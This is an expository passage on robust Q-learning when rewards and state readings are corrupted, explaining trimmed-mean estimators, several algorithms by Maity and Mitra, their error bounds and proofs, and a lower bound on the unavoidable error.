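When honest rewards are bounded and the adversary must stay within the running budget, the threshold matters mostly in the early steps. Once the cut-offs exist, there are too few false rewards to fill the trimmed share at either end, so both cut-offs and the estimate lie within the range of the honest rewards.

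### The error bound

Let dₜ be the largest error of any entry in the Q-table after t steps. Maity and Mitra's main theorem requires ε to be below 1/16 and the step size to be α = log T / ((1−γ)T). With probability at least 1−δ, the final error then satisfies

d_T ≤ d₀/T + O( r̄ / (1−γ)^(5/2) · (log T / √T) · √log(nT/δ) ) + O( r̄√ε / (1−γ) )

where O(·) hides constant factors, which are large here.

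The first term is what remains of the starting error. If the robot starts with a table of zeros, d₀ is 20, and after 10,000 steps this term is 0.002.

The second term is the sampling error. Apart from logarithms, it halves when the number of steps T quadruples. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 316, even before counting the logarithms. The term depends on T and γ in the same way as the bounds for uncorrupted Q-learning that Maity and Mitra cite, so their algorithm has a comparable guarantee when ε is zero.

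The third term is the error floor, which more data does not reduce. It has the same form as the earlier bound, b/(1−γ), but b is now at most a constant times r̄√ε, whatever the adversary sends. The paper's abstract gives the floor as O(ε), but the theorem proves only the weaker O(√ε). When ε is 0.01, √ε is ten times larger than ε. Reducing the floor by a factor of ten requires reducing the share of false rewards by a factor of a hundred.

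Maity and Mitra gave an informal argument that a term of order √ε is unavoidable, and proved a formal lower bound later.

The policy can still be right when the values have a lasting error. Once the sampling error is negligible, the two-room robot picks the right actions if the error in the mean rewards is below the limit of 0.04 found earlier.

*Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL* (Chen et al., 2024) also uses a trimmed mean, adding it to pessimistic value iteration to learn from a fixed dataset with heavy-tailed and corrupted rewards. Pessimistic value iteration lowers its value estimates for actions on which it has little data. The paper shows that, given enough data, the learned policy is optimal if the error due to corruption is smaller than the gap between the actions' values.

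### How the proof works

Maity and Mitra begin by splitting the error in each update. If the learner knew the mean reward and the transition probabilities, the bracket in the update would be exactly (TQₜ)(s,a), where T is the Bellman operator. The actual bracket differs from this by two amounts:

- E = r̃ − R(s,a), the error in the estimated mean reward
- D = γ · [ the best value at the observed next state − the average best value over all next states ]

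They then trace the table back to step 0. Because the Bellman operator is a contraction, earlier errors carry over to the next step only after multiplication by γ. The new contributions are two weighted sums, one of all the D terms so far and one of all the E terms, in which older terms count for less. If the two sums together never exceed some number W, an induction over the steps gives

dₜ ≤ (1 − α(1−γ))ᵗ · d₀ + W/(1−γ)

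With the theorem's step size, the first part is at most d₀/T after T steps. What remains is to find W.

The second step is to show that the table itself stays bounded. The threshold keeps every estimate r̃ at or below 3Cr̄ in size. Maity and Mitra claim that no entry of the table ever exceeds L = 3Cr̄/(1−γ). This is true of a table of zeros. If it is true at one step, then at the next step an entry is at most

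(1−α) · L + α · ( 3Cr̄ + γL )

Since 3Cr̄ equals (1−γ)L, the second bracket is L, and so is the whole expression. The limit therefore holds at every step, with certainty.

The third step bounds the two sums. Given the past, each D term is zero on average because the next state is a fresh random draw, so the D terms are martingale differences. Each has size at most 2γL, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far their weighted sum can stray from zero. With probability at least 1−δ/2, this sum is at most of order L · √(α · log(nT/δ)).

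The theorem has a factor of 1/(1−γ) raised to the power 5/2. L contributes 1 to this exponent, the square root of the step size contributes 1/2, and dividing W by 1−γ contributes another 1.

The E terms do not cancel in this way. A false reward stays in the history and can push every later estimate in the same direction, so Maity and Mitra add up the sizes of the errors. The weights in this sum total at most 1, so the corruption contributes a single Cr̄√ε term to W instead of accumulating over T steps. The sampling error in the reward estimates shrinks as the histories grow, and its contribution to W vanishes as T increases. Dividing Cr̄√ε by 1−γ gives the error floor.

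### Rewards without an upper limit

So far, all honest rewards have been between −r̄ and r̄. A learner that knows this range could use a simpler defence, clipping each reward to the range before averaging. A false reward would then be off by at most 2r̄, so a share ε of them would shift the mean by at most 2εr̄. In the batching paper, Maity and Mitra prove that this estimator's corruption error is of order ε under Huber contamination, which is better than √ε. The trimmed mean becomes useful when honest rewards have no such limit.

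In the last part of the 2024 paper, Maity and Mitra drop the assumption that rewards are bounded. They assume only that the reward for each state-action pair has a mean of at most B in absolute value and a standard deviation of at most σ. The algorithm stays the same, except that r̄ is now the larger of B and σ. The theorem still holds because its proof uses only bounds on the mean and variance of the uncorrupted rewards.

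But a learner that discards every reward above r̄ can now badly misestimate the mean. Suppose four in five visitors to a shop buy nothing and the fifth spends 10. The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so r̄ is 4. The learner discards every 10, is left with only zeros, and estimates the mean as 0. This happens even without an adversary, and more data does not help. With ε at 0.01 and plenty of data, the trimmed mean trims slightly more than 8 per cent at each end. Since about 20 per cent of the rewards are 10, the upper cut-off is 10, and the estimate stays close to 2.

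A higher limit discards fewer honest rewards but lets false ones shift the mean further. If the learner sets every reward larger than K to zero, losing honest rewards changes the mean by at most 2r̄²/K, and false rewards just under the limit can shift it by up to 2εK. With K = r̄/√ε, these bounds are equal and their sum is again of order r̄√ε. In the shop, this limit would be 40, and no honest purchase would exceed it. So a fixed limit can work if it depends on ε as well as r̄. But the trimmed mean takes its cut-offs from each pair's own rewards, so its estimate is accurate for a pair whose rewards vary little, even if r̄ is large.

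*No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) lets the limit grow during training. Its Heavy-Q-Learning algorithm sets a reward to zero if it exceeds the current limit, which grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data when the variance is finite. Any uncorrupted reward, however large, eventually falls within the limit, and unlike the trimmed mean, the method doesn't require a history of rewards. But Zhuang and Sui designed it for heavy-tailed rewards without corruption. An adversary who controls a share ε of the rewards could place each false one just under the limit, so the error in the mean would grow with the limit.

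## Learning from a single stream of experience

The 2024 algorithm relies on synchronous sampling, but a robot moving between real rooms receives only one reward per step, for the pair it has just tried. Maity and Mitra adapted the algorithm to this case in their 2026 paper on asynchronous learning and called the result Robust Async-Q. It still applies the trimmed mean to each pair's history of rewards, but the length of each history depends on how often the learner tries that pair.

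### Random visit counts and rare pairs

Under the behaviour policy from the introduction, the robot tries each of three of its four pairs on only one step in twelve. After 60 steps, it has tried each of the three five times on average. If the steps were independent draws, a given one of these pairs would have at most two rewards in its history in about 11 per cent of runs, and none in about half a per cent.

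If a history contains two rewards and one is false, no estimator can identify the false one. The random number of rewards also causes a problem for the proof, since the trimmed mean's guarantee applies to a fixed number.

Maity and Mitra handle both problems with a burn-in period, during which the learner collects rewards but does not yet learn from them. They first assume independent draws, as if someone moved the robot to a randomly chosen room after every step. The number of visits to a pair is then like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses, and Bernstein's inequality limits how far such a count can be from its average. As a result, after a burn-in of order log(nT/δ)/λmin steps, where n is the number of pairs and T the number of steps, every pair has very probably had at least ¾·λmin·t visits by any later step t.

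This minimum also takes care of the random counts. For each possible count above it, the trimmed mean's guarantee holds with the same failure probability, so the guarantee holds whichever count occurs. The proof can then replace the actual count with the minimum, which only loosens the bound. After the burn-in, the estimate for the visited pair is therefore very likely to lie within

C·r̄ · ( √( 4·log(8/δ₁) / (3·λmin·t) ) + √ε )

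of the true mean. Here r̄ is again the larger of the known limits on the mean and the standard deviation of honest rewards, C is a constant, and δ₁ is the failure probability allowed for one estimate.

The number of false rewards in a history is random too, so Maity and Mitra set the trimmed mean's corruption fraction somewhat above 1.5ε. The excess shrinks as the history grows.

### How Robust Async-Q updates the table

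The learner starts with a table of zeros and an empty history for every pair. At each step t, it does the following:

1. It takes action a in state s, observes the next state s′ and a reward that may be false, and adds the reward to the history of (s,a).
2. It computes the trimmed mean of that history, with δ₁ = δ/(4T).
3. If the estimate is larger in size than a threshold Gₜ, it replaces the estimate with 0. The result is r̃.
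4. It updates the entry for (s,a) as in ordinary Q-learning, with r̃ in place of the reward, and leaves all other entries unchanged.

The threshold depends on the stage of learning:

- during the burn-in: Gₜ = 0
- after that: Gₜ = r̄ + C·r̄ · ( √( 4·log(8/δ₁) / (3·λmin·t) ) + √ε )

With a threshold of zero, every estimate becomes zero, and a table that starts at zero stays at zero. The learner still keeps the rewards in the histories, so when the burn-in ends, the first estimate for each pair uses all the rewards collected for it.

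After the burn-in, the threshold shrinks as the estimates become more reliable. Maity and Mitra set C to about 100 in their experiments. With that value and ε = 0.01, the threshold falls from at most about 31r̄ towards 11r̄. As in the 2024 algorithm, accurate estimates always stay below the threshold.

When the trimmed mean fails and an estimate exceeds the threshold, the 2024 algorithm reduces the estimate to the threshold. Robust Async-Q instead replaces it with zero, which is always within r̄ of the true mean.

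Maity and Mitra's proof requires only a threshold that accurate estimates never exceed and that keeps the Q-table bounded. A constant threshold of 3C·r̄ after the burn-in would also meet both requirements, though they call their threshold the most innovative part of the algorithm and warn that it must be set just right.

### What rare pairs add to the error

The main theorem for Robust Async-Q uses the step size α = log T / (λmin(1−γ)T). The run must be longer than the burn-in and long enough to make α less than 1. With probability at least 1−δ, the largest error in the final table then satisfies

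d_T ≤ d₀/T + O( r̄ / (1−γ)^(5/2) · log T / (λmin^(3/2) · √T) · √log(nT/δ) ) + O( r̄√ε / (λmin(1−γ)) )

These are the same three terms as in the 2024 bound, for the starting error, the sampling error and the error floor, except that the last two also include powers of λmin.

The learner updates the rarest entry on only a fraction λmin of the steps. A step size larger by a factor of 1/λmin makes up for this, so the starting error still falls to d₀/T.

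The random choice of which pair to update adds a new source of sampling error. If the robot visits a pair on one time step in twelve, that pair's entry gets a full update on that step and none on the other eleven. The proof treats this as one twelfth of an update on every step, plus a deviation that averages to zero. This deviation and the noise from the random next state together contribute an error proportional to 1/λmin.

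Errors in the reward estimates contribute a factor of 1/λmin^(3/2), partly because the rarest pair's history contains only about λmin·t rewards. For the two-room robot, 1/λmin is 12 and 1/λmin^(3/2) is about 42. The theorem applies the larger factor, 1/λmin^(3/2), to the whole term.

Maity and Mitra describe the rate as matching that of ordinary Q-learning, which is true of its dependence on T and γ but not on λmin. In their batching paper, they quote a bound for ordinary asynchronous Q-learning that grows only as 1/λmin. For the robot, the robust bound is √12, or about 3.5, times worse than this one.

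The error floor also has a factor of 1/λmin, which makes it 12 times higher for the robot and 1,000 times higher in a problem with 1,000 equally visited pairs. A lower bound in the same paper shows that the rest of the term, √ε/(1−γ) times the scale of the rewards, is unavoidable.

Maity and Mitra's intuition for the extra factor is that poisoned data makes the mean reward of the least-visited pair harder to estimate. But under Huber contamination, a rare pair has fewer rewards than the others and no larger share of false ones. Fewer rewards should slow learning without leaving a larger permanent error.

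The factor enters where the proof adds up past errors in the reward estimates. An error's weight is multiplied by 1−α·λmin at each later step. The proof takes the total weight to be 1/λmin, as if every step contributed an error to a given entry. But a step contributes an error only to the entry for the state-action pair the learner visits, and counting only those visits would reduce the total to about 1. So the factor seems to come from the method of counting rather than from anything the adversary can do, and Maity and Mitra's later batching algorithm has a bound without it.

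### When the scale of the rewards is unknown

Robust Async-Q needs r̄ to set its threshold. A shop entering a new market, for example, may have no idea how large its orders will be. If it sets r̄ far too low, the algorithm will keep rejecting accurate estimates, however much data it collects.

Maity and Mitra's second algorithm, Robust Async-RAQ, does not need this information (the letters RA stand for "reward-agnostic"). It replaces r̄ in the threshold with t^p, where p is a fixed number of at least 1:

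G̃ₜ = t^p + C·t^p · ( √( 4·log(8/δ₁) / (3·λmin·t) ) + √ε )

For any r̄, t^p exceeds r̄ after about r̄^(1/p) steps. If r̄ is 1,000 and p is 5, this takes four steps, since 4⁵ = 1,024. So by the end of the burn-in, the new threshold is already higher than the one the learner would have used if it had known r̄.

However, the new threshold never stops growing. After a billion steps with p = 5, t^p is 10⁴⁵. A threshold that high rejects almost nothing, so in practice the learner depends on the trimmed mean for protection.

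The growing threshold causes more difficulty in the proof. When r̄ is known, no entry of the table can exceed 3C·r̄/(1−γ), but with the growing threshold the only guaranteed limit is 3C·T^p/(1−γ). Earlier proofs bounded the accumulated noise with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which gives a bound proportional to the largest possible size of each term. Ignoring logarithms, the noise bound therefore changes from order 1/√T to order T^p/√T, which grows with T whenever p is at least 1 and so gives no useful limit on the error.

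If p were below ½, this bound would shrink, but slowly, and the threshold would take far too long to grow as large as the rewards. With p = ¼ and r̄ = 1,000, that would take a trillion steps.

Yet the table almost never gets near the limit that is certain to hold. With probability at least 1−2δ₁T, the trimmed means are accurate, which keeps every entry below the old limit of 3C·r̄/(1−γ). Setting aside the rare bad runs and applying Azuma–Hoeffding to the rest is not justified, because this selects runs by what happens later in them. The inequality requires noise that averages zero at each step given the past, and that might no longer be true within the selected runs.

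### Combining a certain limit with a probable one

Maity and Mitra found the tool they needed in *Sharp concentration of the chromatic number on random graphs Gn, p* (Shamir and Spencer, 1987). Shamir and Spencer studied how many colours are needed to colour the points of a random network so that no two linked points share a colour. They showed that this number is predictable, and that in sufficiently sparse networks it almost always falls within a range of five consecutive integers.

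Their proof uses martingales. A martingale is a running total whose next change is zero on average, given everything so far, and the accumulated noise in Q-learning is one. The inequality applies to a martingale X₀, …, Xₙ that starts from a constant and whose changes obey two limits:

- The i-th change is never larger than bᵢ.
- With probability at least 1−r, it is no larger than a much smaller number cᵢ.

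If bᵢ√r is at most cᵢ for every change, then with probability at least 1−δ−2n√r,

|Xₙ − X₀| ≤ √( 32 · log(2/δ) · Σcᵢ² ) + √r · Σbᵢ

The large limits bᵢ appear only after multiplication by √r, so they hardly matter if r is tiny enough.

Suppose a total changes 10,000 times. Each change is normally at most 1, but with probability 10⁻²⁰ it can be as large as a million. With δ = 0.01, Azuma–Hoeffding has to use the limit of a million and bounds the total change at about 326 million. The Shamir–Spencer inequality gives about 1,303, of which the possible huge changes contribute only 1. Azuma–Hoeffding would give 326 if no change could exceed 1, so allowing for the rare huge changes makes the bound about four times as large.

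The proof constructs a second martingale that copies the first but leaves out its oversized changes, those that exceed cᵢ. If the next change has probability √r or more of being oversized, given the past, the copy stops permanently. Otherwise, the copy makes the same change as the original unless that change is oversized, in which case it stays at its current value.

Leaving out these changes can shift the average change away from zero, so the proof subtracts the shift at every step, which keeps the copy a martingale. The shift is at most bᵢ√r, because the omitted changes are no larger than bᵢ and occur with probability below √r. None of the copy's changes exceeds 2cᵢ, so Azuma–Hoeffding applies to it.

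If the original makes no oversized change and the copy never stops, the two differ only by the subtracted shifts, which add up to at most √r·Σbᵢ. The probability that at least one of these conditions fails is at most 2n√r.

In Robust Async-RAQ, r is 2δ₁T. To cancel the factor of T^p in the certain limit, Maity and Mitra require δ₁ to be at most δ²/(128·n²·T^(2p+3)). For the two-room robot, with a billion steps, p = 5 and δ = 0.01, the largest allowed δ₁ is about 5 × 10⁻¹²⁵.

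The trimmed mean can meet even this extreme requirement, because its factor √log(8/δ₁) rises only to about 17, from about 5 when r̄ is known.

### Choosing p

With the same step size and a large enough T, the theorem for Robust Async-RAQ gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

d_T ≤ d₀/T + O( r̄^(1+1/(2p)) / (1−γ)^(5/2) · log T / (λmin^(3/2) · √T) · √log(nT/δ) ) + O( r̄√ε / (λmin(1−γ)) )

The only visible change is an extra factor of r̄^(1/(2p)) in the sampling error, so not knowing the scale of the rewards slows learning but does not raise the error floor.

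The extra factor comes from the early steps, when t^p is still below r̄ and the learner may reject accurate estimates. There are about r̄^(1/p) such steps, and their contribution to the bound grows with the square root of that number. A larger p shortens this phase but makes the certain limit grow faster, which requires a smaller δ₁. The smaller δ₁ lengthens the burn-in and multiplies the error by about √p, a factor that the O(·) notation hides. The table shows both factors for r̄ = 1,000.

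| p | r̄^(1/(2p)) | √p | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

The product is smallest when p equals the natural logarithm of r̄, which is about 6.9 here. The learner can't calculate this without knowing r̄, but the exact value makes little difference. Maity and Mitra suggest a p between 5 and 10 for most practical purposes.

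The product also overstates the combined effect, because the two effects add in the proof rather than multiply. If t^p exceeds r̄ before the burn-in ends, the early phase adds nothing.

### Keeping every τ-th sample

The results so far assume that each step's state is drawn independently. On a real trajectory, a robot in B is still there one step later nine times out of ten.

This dependence fades with time. If the robot is in A now, the probability that it is in A is 50 per cent after one step, 17.5 per cent after five, and 16.7 per cent after ten, which is the same as the long-run share. If the robot starts in B, the probability that it is in A after ten steps is also 16.7 per cent, so the starting room has almost no influence by then.

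Such fading requires the chain of states to be irreducible and aperiodic. Maity and Mitra describe a simple way to check this, using a graph with an arrow from each state to every state that some action can lead to. If every state can be reached from every other by following the arrows, and at least one state has an arrow to itself, then the chain meets both conditions under any behaviour policy that gives every action a nonzero probability in every state.

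The version of Robust Async-RAQ for real trajectories uses only every τ-th sample and discards the rest, including their rewards. Choosing τ requires knowing the chain's mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the distribution of the learner's next observation is within ¼ of its long-run distribution in total variation distance, wherever the chain started. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. After ℓ mixing times, this distance is at most 2^(−ℓ). Maity and Mitra set τ to the mixing time multiplied by log₂(2T/δ), rounded up, which makes the distance at most δ/(2T).

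The samples are then only nearly independent, so the proof uses a technique called coupling, which constructs a second, fully independent sequence alongside the samples the learner keeps. The probability that the two sequences differ anywhere is at most the number of kept samples times the remaining distance, and this product is at most δ/2 for this τ. When the sequences are identical, and the reward noise and false rewards are the same too, the algorithm computes the same Q-table from both. The guarantee for independent samples therefore also applies to the real trajectory, provided that the chain starts from its long-run distribution, which Maity and Mitra assume for convenience.

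Since T steps provide only T/τ samples, the sampling error in the theorem grows by a factor of √τ. Bounds for ordinary Q-learning on a single trajectory also get worse as the mixing time increases. The two-room chain has a mixing time of 3, so with a billion steps and δ = 0.01, τ is 114. The robot uses about 8.8 million of its samples, and the bound on its sampling error is about eleven times larger. The formula gives a larger τ than this example needs because it has to work for any chain. Here, keeping every 26th sample would be enough for the coupling argument to work.

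Discarding samples does not raise the error floor, because rewards in Huber's model are falsified at random, at about the same rate among the kept rewards as among all rewards. But an adversary who could choose which rewards to falsify could attack only the kept ones. These make up less than 1 per cent of the total, so with ε at 0.01, the adversary could falsify every reward the robot uses.

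## Batched updates that tolerate false rewards and false state readings

Robust Async-Q estimates each mean reward from many readings, but it estimates an action's future value from a single observed next state. If that reading is false, the learner has nothing to compare it with. In July 2026, Maity and Mitra published Batch Robust Asynchronous Q-learning (BR-Async-Q), which collects many readings of rewards and next states before it updates the Q-table. It divides training into blocks of steps called epochs, keeps the Q-table fixed during each epoch, and updates every entry once at the end.

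Under the joint corruption model from the introduction, each observed reward is false with probability εR, and each reading of the next state is false with probability εS. The adversary can choose any number as a false reward and any state in the problem as a false reading.

### How a false state reading spreads

The Q-learning update uses the observed next state s′ to estimate future value, as max over a′ of Q(s′,a′). Suppose the two-room robot has a perfect table and stays in B, but its sensor shows room A. The learner then uses a future value of 18 instead of 20, so the bracket in the update becomes 2 + 0.9 × 18 = 18.2, when it should be 20.

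If one in a hundred readings wrongly shows A, the average error per update is only 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018. But Q-learning calculates each value from other estimated values, so an estimate for B that is too low also lowers the next one. The errors add up to 0.018 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.18, and ordinary Q-learning settles at about 19.82 for staying in B. Wang and Zou's learner, described in the introduction, would calculate the same value by design if it allowed for a one-in-a-hundred chance of landing in the poorer room.

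A false reading always reports a state that exists, so the error it causes is limited by how far apart the values in the table are. If the rewards are accurate and lie between −r̄ and r̄, the values lie within r̄/(1−γ) of zero. False readings then shift the average future value by at most 2εS·r̄/(1−γ), and accumulation over repeated updates multiplies this bound by another 1/(1−γ). So even without a defence, false state readings alone cause a long-run error of at most order r̄·εS/(1−γ)².

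Maity and Mitra proved in 2024 that false rewards can make the values in the table arbitrarily wrong, which removes this limit. If false rewards raise the value of one state to a million, a single false reading that indicates this state adds 900,000 to the bracket for an unrelated pair. A defence against both kinds of corruption must therefore keep the values in the table bounded.

The model allows false readings of the next state but assumes that the learner always knows its current state. Maity and Mitra draw the starting state of each step independently, and they expect the analysis to extend to a real trajectory in the same way as for their earlier algorithm. But on a real trajectory, each step starts where the previous one ended, so a learner that always reads its current state correctly could wait one step to find out the true next state. If the false reading persisted instead, the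 learner would assign its next reward to the wrong state-action pair, which the theorem does not cover.

### One epoch, step by step

The learner divides its T steps into K epochs of H steps each. It starts with a table of zeros and does the following in each epoch:

1. It follows the behaviour policy for H steps. After each visit to a pair (s,a), it adds the observed reward to one list for that pair. To a second list, it adds the best value that the frozen table gives for the observed next state.
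2. At the end of the epoch, it computes the trimmed mean of each pair's rewards.
3. If this estimate lies outside the interval from −G to G, it moves the estimate to the nearer end. The result is R̂.
4. It clips each future value to the interval from −B to B and takes the plain average, μ̂.
5. It updates every entry: Q(s,a) ← (1−α) · Q(s,a) + α · [ R̂ + γ·μ̂ ]

If the learner did not visit a pair during the epoch, it sets both estimates to zero. This pulls the pair's entry towards zero without any data to justify it, but sufficiently long epochs make a missed pair very unlikely.

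The mean reward of a state-action pair never changes, so Robust Async-Q can combine rewards from any time. But the future value of a next state changes whenever the table does, so future values collected under changing tables have no single true mean for a robust estimator to find. Freezing the table makes all the uncorrupted values in a pair's list independent estimates of the same number. Maity and Mitra use epochs with a frozen table for groups of learners too, where freezing also makes it easier to tell uncorrupted estimates from false ones.

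The average is also much less noisy than a single reading. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and the rooms' values in the frozen table are 18 and 20. The mean is 19, so each reading is off by 1, while the average of 300 readings is typically off by about 0.06.

Ordinary Q-learning also averages out noise by taking many small steps, but it gives false readings the same weight as uncorrupted ones. A robust estimator needs many readings at once to limit the influence of the extreme ones, and batching provides them for both parts of the update.

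For example, suppose the robot's table is correct at the start of an epoch, one in a hundred rewards for staying in B is −100, and one in a hundred state readings wrongly shows A. If the trimmed mean recovers the true mean reward of 2, the new target is 2 + 0.9 × (0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 18) = 19.982. One update with a step size of 0.5 then lowers the entry from 20 to 19.991. A plain average of the rewards would be 0.98, and the same update would lower the entry to about 19.48.

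### Keeping the table bounded

As in the earlier algorithms, a trimmed mean can fail on rare occasions, and the clipping in step 3 limits the consequences. The threshold is

G = r̄ + C·σ · ( √( 2·log(8/δ₁) / (λmin·H) ) + √εR )

where σ is the known limit on the standard deviation of honest rewards, δ₁ is δ/(4nT), and r̄ and C have the same meaning as in Robust Async-Q. The threshold is the same in every epoch, because the learner starts each one with empty lists.

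If the epochs are long enough, G is at most 3C·r̄. The argument from the 2024 proof then shows that no table entry ever exceeds B = 3C·r̄/(1−γ) in absolute value.

This interval is far wider than necessary. With r̄ = 2 and C = 100, B is 6,000 for the two-room robot, whose largest true value is 20. The true mean lies between −r̄ and r̄, so moving an estimate to the nearest point in that interval never increases its error. The learner could therefore use r̄ as the threshold. This would reduce B to r̄/(1−γ), or 20, and the rest of the proof would still work.

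### Why future values give ε and rewards give √ε

Every future value lies between −B and B, so, as with bounded rewards, a share εS of false readings can shift the average by at most 2B·εS.

The number of false readings is random, so the proof allows for more than the expected share. Among M readings, the share of false ones is very probably at most 1.5εS + 16·log(8/δ)/M, where δ is the failure probability for this one average. With 10,000 readings and εS and δ both at 0.01, we expect 100 false readings and the proof allows for 257. The uncorrupted readings add a sampling error of order B/√M, so the total error in the average is of order B · (εS + 1/√M), ignoring logarithmic factors.

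Rewards have no such interval because even uncorrupted ones may be heavy-tailed, so the trimmed mean's error of order σ√εR remains. If one reward in a hundred is false, σ√εR is a tenth of σ, whereas the same share of false state readings shifts the average future value by at most a hundredth of the interval's width. Maity and Mitra point out that without the interval, their final bound would have contained √εS.

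However, the clipping in step 4 has no effect. Every future value, true or false, is an entry of the frozen table, and clipping the reward estimates already keeps all entries between −B and B. A plain average of the future values would give the same result, so the learner's protection against false state readings comes entirely from its defence against false rewards.

### The error bound

Maity and Mitra's theorem sets the number of epochs to K = 2·log T/(1−γ), rounded up, and the step size to α = log T/((1−γ)K). With probability at least 1−δ, the largest error in the final table, d_K, then satisfies

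d_K ≤ d₀/T + O( r̄/(1−γ)^(5/2) · √( log T · log(nT/δ) / (λmin·T) ) ) + max{ O( σ√εR/(1−γ) ), O( r̄·εS/(1−γ)² ) }

The first two terms are again the starting error and the sampling error. The error floor is now the larger of two terms, one for false rewards and one for false state readings.

The proof follows the error from one epoch to the next. Let d_k be the largest error in the table at the start of epoch k. If the learner could apply the Bellman operator exactly, the target for each entry would be within γ·d_k of the true value. The estimates R̂ and μ̂ add some further error, and Δ is an upper limit on it that very probably holds for all pairs and epochs. The new entry is a mixture of the old entry, with weight 1−α, and the target, with weight α. So

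d_(k+1) ≤ (1−α)·d_k + α·(γ·d_k + Δ) = (1 − α(1−γ))·d_k + α·Δ

In each epoch, the old error shrinks by a factor ρ = 1−α(1−γ), and the new estimates add at most αΔ. After K epochs, the added errors come to at most αΔ · (1 + ρ + ρ² + …), which is αΔ/(α(1−γ)) = Δ/(1−γ). Therefore

d_K ≤ ρ^K · d₀ + Δ/(1−γ)

For a million steps and γ = 0.9, the formulas give 277 epochs of about 3,610 steps and a step size of about 0.499. The error carried over from earlier epochs then shrinks by about 5 per cent per epoch. The table shows the upper bound on the error if the starting error is 20 and each epoch's estimates are off by at most 0.1.

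| Epochs completed | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 7.83 |
| 50 | 2.47 |
| 100 | 1.11 |
| 277 | 1.00 |

The error cannot settle above 0.1/(1−0.9) = 1, and after 277 epochs less than a millionth of the starting error remains. (The theorem also sets a minimum for T, which for the two-room robot is higher than a million.)

The step size cancels out of the last term, so the bound does not depend on a step size near one half. With a step size of 1, the old error would shrink by 10 per cent per epoch. Half as many epochs would then be enough, and each could be twice as long.

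The last step in proving the theorem is to work out the size of Δ. The reward estimates contribute an error of order σ√εR, and the future values contribute one of order r̄·εS/(1−γ), because B is of order r̄/(1−γ). Dividing both by 1−γ gives the two terms of the error floor.

The sampling error in the future values is of order r̄/(1−γ) · √(1/(λmin·H)), ignoring logarithms, and it also gains a factor of 1/(1−γ). Since H = T/K and K is proportional to 1/(1−γ), the square root adds another half power, so the resulting error scales as 1/(1−γ)^(5/2).

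The effective horizon affects which kind of corruption dominates. The next table compares the two terms when false rewards and false state readings are equally common, leaving out constants and the reward scale.

| Discount factor γ | Share of false readings | Reward term | State term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

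The terms are equal when the share of false readings is (1−γ)². With a longer horizon or more corruption, the state term is larger. But it describes a worst case, where false readings confuse states whose values are as far apart as the rewards allow. The robot's rooms differ in value by only 2, so false readings caused a loss of 0.18 in the earlier example. With r̄ = 2, the state term without its constant would be 2.

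### What changes for rare pairs

The reward term of BR-Async-Q's floor doesn't have the factor of 1/λmin that appears in Maity and Mitra's bound for Robust Async-Q. Their lower bound, explained in the next section, doesn't have this factor either, so BR-Async-Q matches that bound up to a constant when only rewards are false.

The factor disappears because, in the recursion, every entry receives one update per epoch, however rarely the learner visits its state-action pair. That update both shrinks the old error and adds new error.

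With batching, λmin affects only the number of readings. In an epoch of 3,610 steps, the robot visits each of its three rare pairs about 300 times and stays in B about 2,700 times. The estimates for the rare pairs are therefore about three times as noisy as the estimate for staying in B, but longer epochs can reduce this noise. The expected share of false readings is the same for every pair.

Maity and Mitra credit the improvement to the lower variance of the updates. But the factor in the earlier bound seems to come from the proof, so Robust Async-Q may not have a higher error floor, even though batching has the better guarantee.

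Maity and Mitra also report that their sampling error grows with 1/√λmin, an improvement on the 1/λmin in Guannan Qu and Adam Wierman's 2020 bound for ordinary Q-learning. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to 1/λmin instead of 1/λmin², which reduces it by a factor of 12 for the robot.

However, *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) had already proved a guarantee with this better dependence for ordinary Q-learning on clean data. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) then showed that the number of steps needs to grow only with 1/(1−γ)⁴, even on a single trajectory. The bound for BR-Async-Q grows with 1/(1−γ)⁵, which means ten times as many steps when γ is 0.9, ignoring constants and logarithms.

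Low-variance updates can do even better when the data is clean. *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019) corrects each noisy update using an accurate estimate made at a fixed reference table. Li and colleagues note that this reduces the number of samples required to order 1/(1−γ)³ under synchronous sampling, and that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent.

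## The error that no algorithm can remove

More data shrinks every term in these bounds except the error floor. When only rewards are false, the floor of BR-Async-Q is of order σ√ε/(1−γ), where σ is the limit on the standard deviation of honest rewards. In their 2026 paper on asynchronous learning, Maity and Mitra proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For any method and any amount of data, there is a problem on which, with probability at least 1/4, the largest error in the table is at least

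c · σ√ε / (1−γ)

The proof assumes Huber contamination and synchronous sampling, and gives c = 1/8. The limit also applies to a learner that observes only one state-action pair per step, because that learner receives less information.

### Two problems that look the same

The proof uses a pair of problems that have different answers but produce the same data. A simple example has one state and one action, so the learner only has to estimate a value. Let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.01.

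| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rewards | always 0 | 10 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 |
| False rewards | always 10 | drawn like the honest ones |
| What the learner sees | 10 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 10 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 |
| Mean honest reward | 0 | 0.1 |
| Q* | 0 | 1 |

In problem B the adversary does nothing useful with the rewards it controls, and in problem A it uses them to imitate problem B. Even with a billion rewards and knowledge of ε, γ and the whole table above, the learner cannot tell which problem it faces. An answer of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 in both problems, and any other answer has a larger error in one of them.

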